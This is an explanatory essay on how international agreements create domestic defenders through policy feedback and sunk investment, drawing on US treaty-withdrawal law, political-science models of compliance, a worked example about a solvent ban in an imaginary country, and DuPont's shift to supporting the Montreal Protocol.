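# How international agreements create domestic stakeholders who defend them, and what this means for AI safety commitments

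## What does it mean for an agreement to create its own defenders?

Some international agreements change who gains and who loses inside the countries that join them. A manufacturer rebuilds a plant to make the product that the agreement permits, or a ministry hires inspectors, and someone in the country would then lose if it left. Political scientists see this as a form of policy feedback, the effect of an existing policy on later politics, which may strengthen or weaken support for the policy. A domestic stakeholder is a person or organisation that gains or loses when their country keeps an agreement. A defender is a stakeholder that uses money, votes, lawsuits or reputation to keep the agreement or its rules in force. An agreement is self-sustaining if its effects produce enough domestic support to keep it in force after its first sponsors have left office. AI safety commitments are promises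 by states or companies to test, limit, report on or secure advanced AI systems, and many are voluntary. Whether they could become self-sustaining is an open question.

Agreements need defenders because they have few other protections. No world authority enforces most of them, and the government that signs one will eventually lose office to people who made no such promise. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required developed countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to an average of 5 percent below 1990 levels. According to the timeline in the Council on Foreign Relations' *UN Climate Talks*, the Clinton administration pushed for the protocol but could not get it ratified, and the next administration abandoned it in March 2001, saying it did not serve the country's economic interest. No American company had a legal duty under the protocol, so few had any reason to defend it.

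### How a country joins, implements, weakens and leaves

American practice illustrates the steps well, partly because recent presidents have gone through them so often. In American law, a treaty is an agreement that the president may ratify only after two-thirds of the Senate consents. The Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements* (2023) cites an estimate that more than 90 percent of the country's international agreements are instead executive agreements, which the president concludes without the Senate's consent, under a statute, an earlier treaty or the president's own constitutional powers. Executive agreements bind the country under international law just as treaties do. Political commitments are not legally binding, though breaking one may have political consequences. The Obama administration treated the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a political commitment.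 No party signed the deal, and its text refers to "voluntary measures".

American courts can't enforce many provisions of an international agreement until Congress passes implementing legislation, a national law that turns the country's commitments into domestic legal duties. An agency then writes rules under that law specifying who must do what and by when. The international commitment and the domestic duties therefore rest on separate legal acts, and each has its own procedure for ending it.

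| Legal act | Who puts it in place | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The president, with two-thirds of the Senate | In practice, the president alone |
| Executive agreement | The president, sometimes under an act of Congress | Usually the president alone; scholars disagree about agreements that Congress approved after signature |
| Political commitment | The president | The president, at any time |
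| Statute | Both houses of Congress and the president, or Congress over a veto | Congress, by the same procedure |
| Agency rule | The agency, within the limits of a statute | The agency, by making a new rule |
| Executive order | The president | The president, at will |

In May 2018 the Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from International Agreements* concluded that a president who withdraws from an agreement would appear to have no power to end the law implementing it. Congress can provide otherwise. Its laws for several bilateral trade agreements lapse on the day the agreement ends, while other laws delay the effect of withdrawal. A new president can reverse a policy much more easily when no statute requires it. President Obama lifted some American sanctions on Iran by executive order and others through waivers that lasted between 120 days and a year. A new president needed only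 to issue another order and let the waivers expire to bring the sanctions back, and President Trump restored them in 2018.

A government that dislikes an agreement can weaken it without leaving. An agency can loosen a rule, grant exemptions or stop inspecting, and Congress can cut the enforcement budget. Nevitt and Patel (2026), in *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?*, point to the repeal of the "endangerment finding", the Environmental Protection Agency's formal conclusion that greenhouse gases threaten public health. Federal limits on vehicle emissions had depended on that finding, which the agency could repeal without a vote in Congress.

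Under international law, a country leaving an agreement must follow the agreement's exit clause. If there is no clause but the agreement implies a right to leave, the default is twelve months' notice. The Paris Agreement of 2015, under which countries set their own climate targets, allowed no notice of withdrawal until it had been in force for three years, and notice takes effect a year after that at the earliest. This kind of waiting period protects a new agreement much better than an old one. When President Trump announced in June 2017 that he would leave, the earliest he could do so was 4 November 2020. President Biden rejoined soon after taking office. By Trump's second term the three-year bar had expired, and the United Nations' official notice, *United States of America* (2025), dates his withdrawal to 27 January 2025 and its effect to exactly one year later.

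The US Constitution does not specify who can end a treaty. In the nineteenth century, presidents ended treaties together with Congress or the Senate, but after about 1900 they began to do so alone, and that became the norm. Judges have declined to intervene. In 1979 the Supreme Court disposed of a challenge to President Carter's termination of the defence treaty with Taiwan without ruling on the constitutional question. A district court likewise dismissed a suit by 32 House members over US withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, an arms control agreement with Russia. Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the State Department, argues that leaving a treaty should require the same approval as joining it, but no court has adopted his rule.

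The latest US withdrawal shows how little the Senate's consent now protects a treaty. The Senate approved the United Nations climate convention, the parent treaty of the Paris Agreement, without a dissenting vote in 1992. In January 2026 President Trump announced that the United States would leave it, along with more than 60 other agreements and organisations. He did not consult the Senate, and the withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). Nevitt and Patel expect the withdrawal to stand. They think a later president could use the 1992 vote to rejoin, and could be back in both the convention and the Paris Agreement within 120 days of taking office. That would help the convention's supporters, but it also means that US membership may depend on who is president.

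### New policies, new politics

If an agreement is formally this easy to leave, its survival depends heavily on who would object to leaving. In 1935 the American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider wrote of the tariff that "new policies create a new politics". Import duties had helped build industries that could not survive without them, and those industries fought to keep the duties. Businesses hurt by the tariff adapted or closed, and so stopped opposing it.

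Political scientists were slow to follow this up because most of them studied how politics shapes policy and seldom the reverse. Pierson (1993), in *When Effect Becomes Cause*, gathered the research that had begun to examine policy's effects on politics. He described two ways a policy can affect later politics: by giving people resources and incentives, and by giving them information they use to work out where their interests lie.

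He noted that interest groups often form after a policy is adopted rather than before. In one example, from Theda Skocpol's history of American Civil War pensions, veterans organised in earnest only after Congress had begun to make the pensions more generous. Policies also change what officials can do. When the Great Depression arrived, Sweden already had a public works administration and could build a job-creation programme on it. British officials had experience with unemployment insurance and found it much easier to expand benefits than to create jobs.

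The part of Pierson's account most relevant to treaties is what he called lock-in. People and companies learn skills, buy equipment and choose where to live on the assumption that a policy will last. Money they spend to comply with a rule, and cannot recover if the rule is removed, is a sunk investment. His main case is Social Security, the American public pension, which pays today's pensioners out of today's contributions. A switch to private saving would make one generation pay twice, once for its parents' retirement and once for its own. Pierson argues that this put privatisation out of Ronald Reagan's reach. The British scheme had not had time to mature, and Margaret Thatcher was able to move a good deal of pension provision into private hands. The comparison is more persuasive than a single success story because the two leaders had similar convictions but got different results. Drawing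 on the economist Brian Arthur's work on technology, Pierson expected lock-in where set-up costs are high and people improve with practice. It is also more likely where each person's benefit depends on others making the same choice, or where people back whichever option they expect to win.

None of this guarantees that supporters will outnumber opponents. Those who lose from a policy may organise to resist it, which is known as counter-mobilisation. For example, American regulatory laws of the early 1970s applied across many industries at once, and executives who had previously had little in common found that they now shared interests. They founded or revived lobbies that represented business as a whole, such as the Business Roundtable and the Chamber of Commerce.

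Pierson conceded that his evidence was illustrative and that nobody knew how common these effects were. In *When and How New Policy Creates New Politics*, Jacobs and Mettler later studied public opinion on the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 American health insurance law. They argued that feedback does not always occur and that partisanship can offset it.

Climate policy has been a harder test still. Governments in Australia, Canada, Germany, Spain and the United States have all cut back or scrapped climate measures, including renewable energy subsidies that had obvious beneficiaries. Part of the reason is probably that a limit on emissions imposes costs on a fairly small number of companies now, for a benefit that everybody will share decades later, so the losers have much more reason to organise than the winners do. A pension, by contrast, gives money to people who know they receive it. Much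 of the early research also started from policies that had survived and traced their history backwards, so it was poorly suited to learning how often policies fail to create loyal supporters.

### Where defenders come from

An agreement may have vocal supporters that it did not create. Environmental campaigners who lobbied for a climate treaty will lobby against leaving it, and so will a company that already sold cleaner products before the treaty. Their support is useful, but they would have taken that side anyway, so it isn't evidence that the agreement changed anyone's interests.

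Opponents who become supporters are better evidence that an agreement creates its own defenders. In the best-known case, chemical companies that had resisted controls on their own products came to support the ozone treaty. Such a change takes money and lobbyists away from the treaty's opponents and gives them to its supporters. It depends on the company having something else to sell, so it is more likely for a chemical manufacturer, which may be able to make a substitute, than for a coal mine, which has only coal. In *The Green Spiral*, Kelsey uses this kind of feedback between policy and industry to explain why some environmental negotiations succeed while others stall after a modest start.

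Other defenders exist because of the policy. A testing laboratory may open because a rule requires certificates, or a bureau may open to issue permits. The American Farm Bureau Federation is the classic domestic example. Federal officials helped launch it, and the economist Mancur Olson even wrote that the government created it. Pierson recounts that the farm policies of the 1930s strengthened an alliance of prosperous farmers, and that the Farm Bureau then often worked with conservatives in Congress against other programmes of the liberal Democrats. A group of this sort defends its own benefit and may not share the wider aims of the people who provided it.

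Four kinds of defender matter most for international agreements. Firms have money and lawyers, and can estimate how many jobs a repeal would eliminate. Regional governments, such as the American states, can write an agreement's standards into their own law, within the limits of the national constitution. Agencies have records and trained staff, but they answer to the government that may want to leave. Professions, including inspectors, auditors and research scientists, supply knowledge that the rules cannot work without. But when a private group controls information or skilled people that a policy depends on, it gains leverage over that policy. This can lead to regulatory capture, in which rules are bent toward the interests of those they regulate or reward. All four kinds of defender work mainly through ordinary domestic politics, which the political scientist Xinyuan Dai has modelled as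 a source of compliance in its own right.

### Two measures of survival

An agreement's survival in a country has two parts, formal membership and force at home. Formal membership is a matter of record, and on any given date the answer is yes or no. Force at home is the extent to which the agreement's rules still govern what people and companies there do. It is harder to establish and comes in degrees. It depends on the wording of the law, the exemptions, the number of inspectors and whether anybody ever pays a fine.

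Suppose a country called Norland joins an agreement to phase out a toxic solvent. Its parliament bans the solvent from paint, an agency hires 40 inspectors, and a paint maker spends $30 million on a plant for a water-based substitute. Then a new government takes office and withdraws from the agreement, but it lacks the votes to repeal the ban, so factories still may not use the solvent. Now suppose the new government instead stays in the agreement and sends a delegation to every meeting, but dismisses 38 of the inspectors and exempts any factory that claims hardship. Factories start putting the solvent in paint again, even though Norland is still a member.

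The paint maker would care far more about the second outcome. Its $30 million is safe as long as the domestic ban holds, and unless its exports depend on Norland's membership, it has little reason to spend anything on getting the country back in. If the exemptions let competitors undercut it with the old product, membership will not save the plant. Companies with sunk investments will therefore probably fight hardest for the domestic rule and may do little to preserve membership.

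## By what steps does a beneficiary keep a government in an agreement?

A company that profits from an agreement protects it only if five steps all succeed. The agreement's rules must change what the company earns, and the company must invest because of them. It must then notice when someone threatens the rules, organise a response, and have some influence over the officials who decide. An agency whose budget depends on the rules goes through much the same steps. If each step had an 80 percent chance of succeeding, independently of the others, all five would succeed only about a third of the time.

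### Where the chain breaks

Some agreements require nothing that firms weren't going to do anyway. *Compliance with International Agreements* (Simmons, 1998) distinguishes compliance (behaviour that matches the rules) from effectiveness (progress on the problem). A country can comply fully with a badly designed agreement that has little effect on pollution. If the agreement also does little to change what firms do, nobody earns more because of it and nobody has a new reason to defend it.

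Even when a rule has force, a firm may wait before investing. A plant takes years to pay for itself, so the firm has to guess whether the rule will last that long. If most firms expect the next government to repeal the rule, few will build, and that government will then meet little resistance to repeal.

Threats can also be hard to see. A president's withdrawal from a treaty makes the news, but an exemption may be buried in a long technical rule, and a cut in inspections may need no public announcement. Large firms pay lawyers to read draft rules, but people who benefit from cleaner air mostly don't. Governments can also deny or excuse what they have done. For *Smoke and Mirrors*, Morse and Pratt (2025) ran survey experiments with the American public and with foreign policy officials from many countries, who read about foreign governments accused of military aggression or human rights abuses.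 Support for punishment fell when the accused government denied the facts or pleaded special circumstances. A rebuttal from an international organisation cancelled the effect of a denial but only part of the effect of a plea. Participants were judging foreign governments, so the results may not carry over to voters judging their own. Governments also try to undermine monitors. In *Blaming the Refs*, Özkaraca and Pratt (2026) study governments that attack the credibility of election observers or bring in compliant "zombie" monitors to approve the vote.

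Beneficiaries who see the threat may still leave the work to each other. If one producer pays for the lawsuit that saves a rule, its competitors benefit for free. A trade association can split the cost among its members, but those members may include firms that never converted and would be glad to see the rule end.

Finally, the beneficiary needs leverage. Environmental lobby groups seem to have some, since Neumayer, Damania and Gates found that they tend to make environmental policy stricter. But the beneficiary must be able to influence the official who holds the relevant power. In the United States, a manufacturer with allies in Congress may be able to protect a statute, but it has much less influence over a treaty withdrawal that the president can carry out alone. Legislators' party loyalty can also outweigh their interest in protecting a local factory, as may have happened in the repeal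 of American clean-energy subsidies.

### Pressure from abroad and pressure at home

Many scholars explain why governments keep agreements by how other governments will respond. The economist Scott Barrett argued that, with no world authority to enforce it, an environmental treaty can survive only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that each country does better by joining and complying than by staying out or cheating, given how the others would respond. (A self-sustaining agreement, by contrast, survives because of support at home.) *The political feasibility of potent enforcement in a post-Kyoto climate agreement* draws on Barrett's work to explain why it is hard to make climate treaties self-enforcing. Cutting emissions is expensive, and no country can be excluded from the benefits of other countries' cuts, so each is tempted to let the rest pay. Making it worthwhile for every country to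 join and comply will take incentives such as trade penalties or payments.

Other scholars in this tradition put more weight on reputation, since a government that breaks its word may find it harder to get agreements later. Simmons also describes a reason why governments so often leave penalties out of agreements. George Downs and David Rocke argued that members of GATT, the postwar trade agreement, kept its enforcement weak because each feared that its own domestic industries might one day force it to break the rules.

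Xinyuan Dai started from a treaty with hardly any penalties. Sulfur from power stations and factories can travel hundreds of miles before it falls as acid rain, so a country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost but shares the benefit with its neighbours. In 1985, twenty-one countries nevertheless agreed to cut sulfur emissions by at least 30 percent from their 1980 level by 1993. In *International Institutions and National Policies* (2007), Dai points out that most of them reported meeting the target, and some reported much deeper cuts. The monitoring programme measured only overall pollution levels, and the book's *Introduction* explains that the convention relied on each government's own report to judge its compliance. Other countries were therefore poorly placed to detect cheating, let alone punish it.

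Her explanation, which she set out formally in *Why Comply?* (2005), is the domestic constituency mechanism. The players in her game are a government that wants to stay in office and groups of citizens, some of which gain if the government complies with the agreement and some of which lose. The government decides how far to comply, knowing that these groups can reward or punish it at the next election. A group's weight in that decision depends on its electoral leverage and its information. Electoral leverage is how much the group's support affects the government's chances of staying in office. Information is how well the group can tell what the government has done, which matters because a government has little to fear from voters who can't tell whether it kept its promise.

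A rough calculation, much simpler than Dai's game, shows how the two combine. Suppose 100,000 voters want their government to cut sulfur, but only 10 percent of them would find out if it didn't. The government would then lose 10,000 votes by breaking its promise. Suppose also that 20,000 coal and power workers oppose the cuts, and 90 percent of them would notice if the government went ahead. It would lose 18,000 votes by complying, so it breaks its promise even though most of the voters who care want it kept. Then an international body starts publishing each country's emissions, and the share of the larger group who would find out rises to 25 percent. The government would now lose 25,000 votes by breaking its promise, so it complies, although the international body has imposed no penalty. Dai thinks a weak institution can have a strong effect in this way. It helps most those who knew little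 before, because people like the power workers already knew what the cuts would do to their jobs.

The behaviour of West Germany and Britain fits this account. West Germany had resisted controls in the 1970s. In 1982 a government report found pollution damage across 560,000 hectares, nearly 8 percent of the country's forest, and Germans could see the dying trees. *Transboundary Air Pollution in Europe* (1983) describes how the government became more determined to act, while British officials saw no serious acidification at home and refused new controls. Britain stayed out of the 1985 agreement.

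This is weaker evidence for the model than it first appears. Dai herself presents acid rain as an illustration. Governments reported their own compliance figures, and critics of the 1985 agreement argued that a 30 percent cut was too small to do much for the environment. The countries that chose to sign were also the ones most willing to cut. Countries differed more in a second sulfur agreement in 1994, when Germany promised to cut its emissions by 87 percent and Greece by only 4 percent, according to Patt in *Transboundary air pollution*. But the negotiators had set unequal targets to protect sensitive soils and lakes at the lowest total cost, so domestic pressure alone can't explain the gap.

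Dai's model doesn't require an agreement to create its own supporters. Germans who cared about their forests, for example, would have wanted less sulfur pollution even without a treaty. But policy feedback can add supporters, as when a rule pays manufacturers to make filters for power stations and they become a new interest group in her model.

### Elections can work against an agreement

*The Conditional Nature of Democratic Compliance* (Dai 2006) shows why democracies keep their international agreements better than dictatorships only under certain conditions. Elections make politicians more responsive to the groups that have leverage and information, which helps an agreement if those groups want compliance and hurts it if they oppose it.

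Trade agreements are a good place to look for the harmful case, because they mostly benefit consumers, who are numerous and inattentive, at the expense of particular industries. In *Democratic Differences*, Rickard examined complaints filed from 1980 to 2003 against democratic governments under GATT and its successor, the World Trade Organization (WTO). She compared countries where parties win seats in proportion to their national vote with countries, such as the United States, where the candidate with the most votes in a district wins the seat. District-based systems give local industries more power. In an example Rickard borrows from another scholar, an industry with 100 employees makes up 10 percent of a district of 1,000 voters but only 0.1 percent of a district of 100,000.

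Rickard estimated that among well-established democracies, winner-take-all voting raised the probability of breaking the rules on narrow industry favours in a given year by nearly 7 percentage points. The expected number of violations was about four times as high as under proportional voting. Excluding the United States made the effect slightly larger. In a broader sample of democracies, the increase in probability was closer to 4 points. Rickard had to measure violations by formal complaints, so her count omits any that no foreign government challenged. However, complainants win about 90 percent of WTO cases, which suggests that few complaints are frivolous.

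In March 2002 the United States imposed tariffs of 30 percent on imported steel. The Republicans needed votes in the steel-producing states of Ohio and Pennsylvania in that year's congressional elections. The WTO ruled the tariffs illegal in November 2003, and the European Union, Japan and China announced plans to retaliate. President Bush lifted the tariffs the next month. The kinds of pressure Barrett and Dai describe probably worked together here, because retaliation would have hurt American exporters who had no stake in steel and could now complain to their own representatives.

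District-based elections favour concentrated local interests, whichever side they are on. They hurt trade rules in Rickard's study because the concentrated interests were protected producers. If an agreement created a profitable factory in a marginal district, the same electoral system ought to help protect the agreement.

### When the losers organise as well

An agreement's opponents can hire lobbyists too, and the political scientist Stephen Chaudoin built a model that includes both sides. In the model, an international institution first decides whether to speak out, for instance by announcing that a government has broken the rules. Two groups inside the country, one for compliance and one against it, then choose at the same time how much effort to put into lobbying. The probability that the government complies depends on the pro-compliance group's effort relative to its opponent's.

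A simple version sets that probability at a/(a + b), where supporters of the agreement spend a and opponents spend b. If the sides are equal, supporters have a 50 percent chance. Doubling their spending raises it to 67 percent if the opponents do nothing, but if the opponents double theirs too, the chance returns to 50 percent. Outside encouragement also matters much less in a lopsided contest. Supporters with a tenth of their opponents' resources have a 9 percent chance, and doubling their effort raises it only to 17 percent. Supporters with ten times their opponents' resources go from 91 to 95 percent. Chaudoin concludes that an institution can do most when the two sides are about evenly matched.

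Chaudoin's example comes from the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for war crimes, crimes against humanity and genocide. Kenya joined in 2005. After its 2007 election led to widespread violence, the court pursued six prominent Kenyans from both sides. Two of them, Uhuru Kenyatta and William Ruto, had been on opposite sides in 2007 but now shared an interest in defying the court. They formed an alliance and won the 2013 presidential election. Kenyatta seems to have lost many votes because of the case in regions where his support had been moderate, and very few where it had been strong or weak. Chaudoin's model predicts this pattern.

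The court had gained supporters too, but mostly among its suspects' political rivals. In a January 2012 poll, 82 percent of people in the western region of Nyanza were happy that the court was pursuing the six suspects, against 44 percent in the Central region, where some of them were popular. Kenya remained a member of the court, but the court's power over the country's leaders largely failed, and in December 2014 the prosecutor withdrew the charges against Kenyatta for lack of evidence. Other suspects also did well with voters. Hillebrecht (2020), in *International criminal accountability and the domestic politics of resistance*, notes that five of the court's 32 indictees ran for high office after their indictments and that all five won. Suspects with little chance of winning probably didn't run, so this doesn't mean that an indictment wins votes.

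A reader of Duck of Minerva raised a good objection to the model. Before a country joins an agreement, the industries that like things as they are have usually organised already, and those that would gain from change have not. Joining prompts the second group to organise, while the first can do little more than it already does, so the balance should shift towards compliance. The post's author replied that nobody spends everything they have to defend a position that no one is attacking. Groups that benefit from existing policy have often increased their efforts once challenged. Which of them is right presumably varies by industry, because opponents can offset a new defender only if they aren't already spending at their limit.

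Some voters may defend an agreement simply because their country made a promise. *Promises or Policies?* (Chaudoin 2012) tested this in a survey about a fictional decision to impose trade barriers. Some respondents learned that the barriers would break an international agreement, while others heard a different argument against them. News of the broken promise lowered approval in the sample as a whole, but the effect came from people with no opinion on trade, and those who already favoured or opposed free trade barely reacted. In a follow-up survey, the prospect of foreign retaliation and a dislike of lawbreaking both moved opinion more than inconsistency did. *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance* (Tingley and Tomz) found that foreign criticism made Americans more supportive of complying with the Paris Agreement. Such opinions may help at the margin, but a worker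 who stands to lose her job because of an agreement is unlikely to support it just because her government signed it.

### Three producers and their opponents

Illustrative numbers make the effect of organisation easier to see. In Norland, the imaginary country that banned a toxic solvent from paint, three producers make the permitted substitute. Each earns $5 million a year from the ban, after running costs but before the cost of its plant. A million buyers each pay $20 a year more for paint. In total, the buyers lose $20 million a year and the producers gain $15 million, not counting the health benefits that were the reason for the ban.

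A buyer who spends an afternoon writing to a legislator uses more than $20 worth of time, and one letter is unlikely to change anything. A producer can spend $1 million on lobbying and still profit if the lobbying keeps the ban in place for another year. So only the producers lobby, even though the buyers together have more at stake. Political scientists call the producers' interest concentrated and the buyers' diffuse.

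If the buyers are instead ten retail chains that lose $2 million a year each, the total loss is still $20 million, but every chain has a lawyer, and ten chief executives can meet in one room. If the ban's chance of survival is again a/(a + b), where a is now what the producers spend and b is what their opponents spend, each side spends until another dollar would add less than a dollar in expected gain. The last dollar adds the producers' stake times b/(a + b)² for the producers, and the opponents' stake times a/(a + b)² for the opponents. Both amounts equal one dollar when the two sides stop, so they spend in proportion to their stakes. The ban's chance of survival is therefore the producers' stake divided by the sum of the two stakes.

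The relevant stake depends on how well each side organises, because a firm acting alone considers only its own gains and losses, while an association that can collect money from all its members considers all of theirs.

| Opponents of the ban | Chance it survives if everyone acts alone | Chance it survives if both sides pool their money |
|---|---|---|
| A million buyers losing $20 each | Almost 100% | 43% |
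| Ten chains losing $2 million each | 71% | 43% |

The right-hand column is the same in both rows because the total loss is the same. But a million buyers are very unlikely to pool their money, while ten chains could do it within a week. Against the chains, the producers' odds fall from near certainty to slightly worse than even. The calculation leaves out votes, which could help the buyers. A politician who made the price of paint a campaign issue would organise them for free.

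Kirkpatrick notes that in agreements to protect shared resources such as fisheries, the people with a concentrated interest are often those who gain from breaking the rules. Such an agreement, like a limit on emissions, starts out in the same position as Norland's buyers. It needs to give somebody a large and visible gain to win defenders as committed as its opponents.

### How sunk investment changes the stakes

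Suppose that each producer needs a $30 million plant to make the substitute, and that the plant has no other use and will earn $50 million over its ten-year life if the ban survives. If the ban is repealed before a producer builds its plant, the producer keeps its $30 million and loses only the $20 million profit it expected. If the repeal comes right after the plant is built, the producer loses the full $50 million, because it can no longer recover what it spent. Building the plant therefore gives it a much stronger reason to defend the ban, even though its expected earnings haven't changed.

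Over ten years the retail chains stand to lose a combined $200 million. If both sides pool their money, the ban's chance of survival is 23 percent before the three plants exist and 43 percent afterwards. Once the chains have found new suppliers and retrained their staff, going back to the old paint might save each of them only $500,000 a year, or $50 million in total over ten years. The ban's chance of survival then rises to 75 percent. Most of the increase from 23 percent comes from weaker opponents.

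Firms have to decide whether to build before they know any of this, and what they believe in the first two years can determine whether the ban becomes secure or collapses. Suppose Norland holds an election in two years, and the winner will either repeal the ban or keep it permanently. A new plant will have earned $10 million by then. It will need $20 million more to break even, and will earn $40 million more if the ban survives, so building is worthwhile only if the producer thinks the ban has at least an even chance. If the producer expects the chains to convert, it will put the chance at 75 percent and build. If it expects them to fight, it will put the chance at 43 percent and not build, and the ban will go into the election with no factories behind it and a 23 percent chance of surviving.

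The producer's stake in the ban also shrinks as its plant ages. A repeal would cost the firm $25 million after five years but only $5 million in the plant's final year, so by then it has little reason left to defend the ban unless it decides to build again.

One of three ways that investment of this kind can protect an agreement is by making it harder to leave, because factories close, workers lose their jobs and the owners complain to legislators. This turns stakeholders into defenders, and it can keep a country in an agreement that its government would rather leave. Owners still care most about the domestic rule, which is the subject of the American refrigerant dispute of 2026.

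Investment can also make leaving less useful. If Norland's chains have already switched, repealing the ban saves them little, because they have already paid most of the cost. The government may leave the agreement anyway to please its supporters, but the shops will go on selling the same paint. The same investment can even reduce the number of defenders, since a producer whose customers would stay with it after a repeal has little reason to pay for a campaign against one.

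Finally, investment can make it easier for a country to rejoin an agreement. Plants, trained inspectors and testing methods may outlast a few years outside it, and a later government can start using them again much faster than it could replace them. They don't prevent the exit, and they do little to keep the rules in force while the country is out. This capacity also shrinks as inspectors find other jobs and owners sell their equipment. A president might rejoin the Paris Agreement within months, but rehiring a dismissed inspectorate would probably take longer.

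Companies' public statements are a poor guide to which of these effects is at work. A manufacturer that announces, the day after a withdrawal, that it will keep making the new product has shown that the withdrawal changed little for its business, but not whether it tried to stop it. Its lobbying records would be a better place to find that out.

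## Why did chemical companies come to support the ozone treaty?

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits production and trade of chemicals that destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere, where ozone absorbs much of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Its main targets at first were chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, which manufacturers used in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans, and to make foam and clean electronics. The companies that made CFCs resisted controls for more than a decade, but by 1991 the largest of them was asking the American government to speed up the ban.

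People often cite chemical companies' support for the ozone treaty as proof that a treaty can turn its opponents into defenders. Whether it is proof depends on when the companies changed sides, because a company that did so before the treaty existed may have had another reason.

### From resistance to a phase-out

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, break down and release chlorine. A single chlorine atom could destroy many ozone molecules, because the reactions don't use it up. The American company DuPont had the most to lose if they were right. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) puts its share of CFC production capacity at more than half in the United States and nearly a quarter worldwide. DuPont promised to stop production if credible research found a significant threat to health or the environment.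 In the meantime it asked for a delay of two or three years, and a spokesman warned that industries connected with CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans.

In 1975, before the federal government acted, the consumer products company Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in its spray cans. Other brands followed, which put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk, and by the end of the decade the federal government had banned nonessential aerosol uses. European governments refused to ban these uses, so producers such as Britain's ICI and France's Atochem kept selling CFCs for spray cans. Maxwell and Briscoe cite an estimate that American producers lost 20 percent of the world market. Those producers had more plants than they needed, and for over a decade they could not raise prices faster than inflation.

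In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to extend the controls to other uses. DuPont helped to organise a trade association of producers and users, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to oppose the proposal. The threat of regulation soon faded because the National Academy of Sciences cut its forecast of ozone loss to between 2 and 4 percent and the Reagan administration had no enthusiasm for new rules. DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes. Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* puts the total cost of that research at about $70 million for the second half of the 1970s, but other published figures are as low as $3 million or $4 million a year.

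British scientists reported the Antarctic "ozone hole" in 1985. It was far larger than anyone had predicted, and its cause was still uncertain. The next year two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, calculated that continued growth in CFC production would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario they tried. Steed and the Alliance's director, Kevin Fay, also believed that strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted first. In September 1986 the Alliance, and then DuPont, announced support for an international limit on CFC production. DuPont said that companies could mass-produce substitutes in about five years if they had an incentive to do so. That admission greatly strengthened the case for ending CFC production within a decade.

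DuPont itself wanted 20 to 30 years. The protocol governments signed in September 1987 was a compromise that required a 50 percent cut in CFCs by the end of the century. When a group of senators urged DuPont in February 1988 to stop making CFCs, the company replied that the science did not justify drastic cuts. On 15 March, NASA's Ozone Trends Panel, whose only industry member was McFarland, reported that the northern hemisphere had already lost between 1.7 and 3 percent of its ozone, and up to 6 percent in winter. Later that month, DuPont announced that it would end CFC production.

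### How the treaty made substitutes pay

Companies expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of the most common CFCs, according to Maxwell and Briscoe. No refrigerator maker would pay that while CFCs were legal and plentiful, so the substitutes had no market until governments created one. The protocol shrank the supply of CFCs by capping each member's consumption (production plus imports minus exports) at its 1986 level and then lowering the cap in steps. Because imports counted, a country could not meet its target by closing its own plants and buying CFCs from abroad.

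Suppose a CFC sells for $1 a kilogram and its substitute for $5. Without a cap, nobody buys the substitute. If the government then halves the supply of CFCs, buyers bid up their price, and once it reaches $5 the substitute can compete. Companies with CFC quotas can meanwhile earn an extra $4 on each kilogram, since CFCs cost no more to make than before. A company that sells both chemicals can therefore profit from the cap through sales of the substitute and through the higher price of CFCs.

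Most users could afford the higher price, since refrigerant is a tiny part of a refrigerator's cost. If a $600 refrigerator holds $1 worth of CFC, a tenfold price rise adds $9, or 1.5 percent. Owners of existing equipment had more to worry about, because a substitute might not work in a machine built for CFCs. User industries mainly wanted enough time to switch as they introduced new models.

The plan would have failed if factories in countries outside the treaty could have kept selling CFCs at $1. Members therefore agreed to ban CFC imports from non-members starting in 1990 and CFC exports to them starting in 1993, and later to ban imports of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. Non-members that could show they were obeying the limits were exempt. Barrett thought a treaty needed trade penalties like these to be self-enforcing. The penalties gave countries that wanted to export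 air conditioners a good reason to join, and gave chemical companies that built plants for substitutes some protection from cheap competition.

The protection was incomplete because developing countries that joined had ten extra years to meet the limits. Factories there could still make CFCs legally, and by the mid-1990s smugglers were bringing CFCs into the United States.

American law turned the national cap into duties for individual companies. The EPA gave each producer a quota based on its 1986 output. In 1990 Congress added Title VI to the Clean Air Act, which gave the phase-out its own statutory schedule. Congress also taxed CFCs, at a rate that reached $5.35 a pound by 1995. The tax took back some of the windfall from scarcity and narrowed the price gap between CFCs and substitutes.

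### Profit, science or fear of regulation?

Maxwell and Briscoe give the best-known account of DuPont's motives. CFCs had become a poor business, bringing in about $600 million a year, only 2 percent of DuPont's sales. In the early 1980s, its after-tax operating income from them was about 3 percent of revenue. DuPont could expect higher margins on the substitutes because they required difficult chemistry and plants costing hundreds of millions of dollars, which few rivals could match. DuPont's CFC patents had expired in the 1940s, so it did not change sides because they were running out, contrary to what some observers have suggested.

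The profit DuPont could make from a ban does not explain why it waited until 1986 to support one. Its margins were already weak in the late 1970s, and its chemists had identified several possible replacements for CFCs. The company dropped them because, as its later chairman Richard Heckert wrote, they "could never hope to compete" with cheaper CFCs. The difference in the mid-1980s was that governments might ban CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe likewise treat science, politics and profit as all necessary to the treaty.

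The behaviour of European companies is the best evidence that the threat of regulation mattered. They too had the skills to make substitutes, and Maxwell and Briscoe think their long-term interests were the same as DuPont's. Yet they were slow to accept any limit, and Atochem opposed the treaty until the negotiations ended. They had not been through an aerosol ban, and their governments were not threatening them with new laws. DuPont had already lost customers to competitors whose governments let them keep selling, so it wanted any new controls to apply to those competitors too. Its support for the treaty depended on assurances that European producers would gain no advantage from it. The comparison is imperfect, because European producers also had more aerosol sales left to lose and suspected that DuPont was ahead in developing substitutes.

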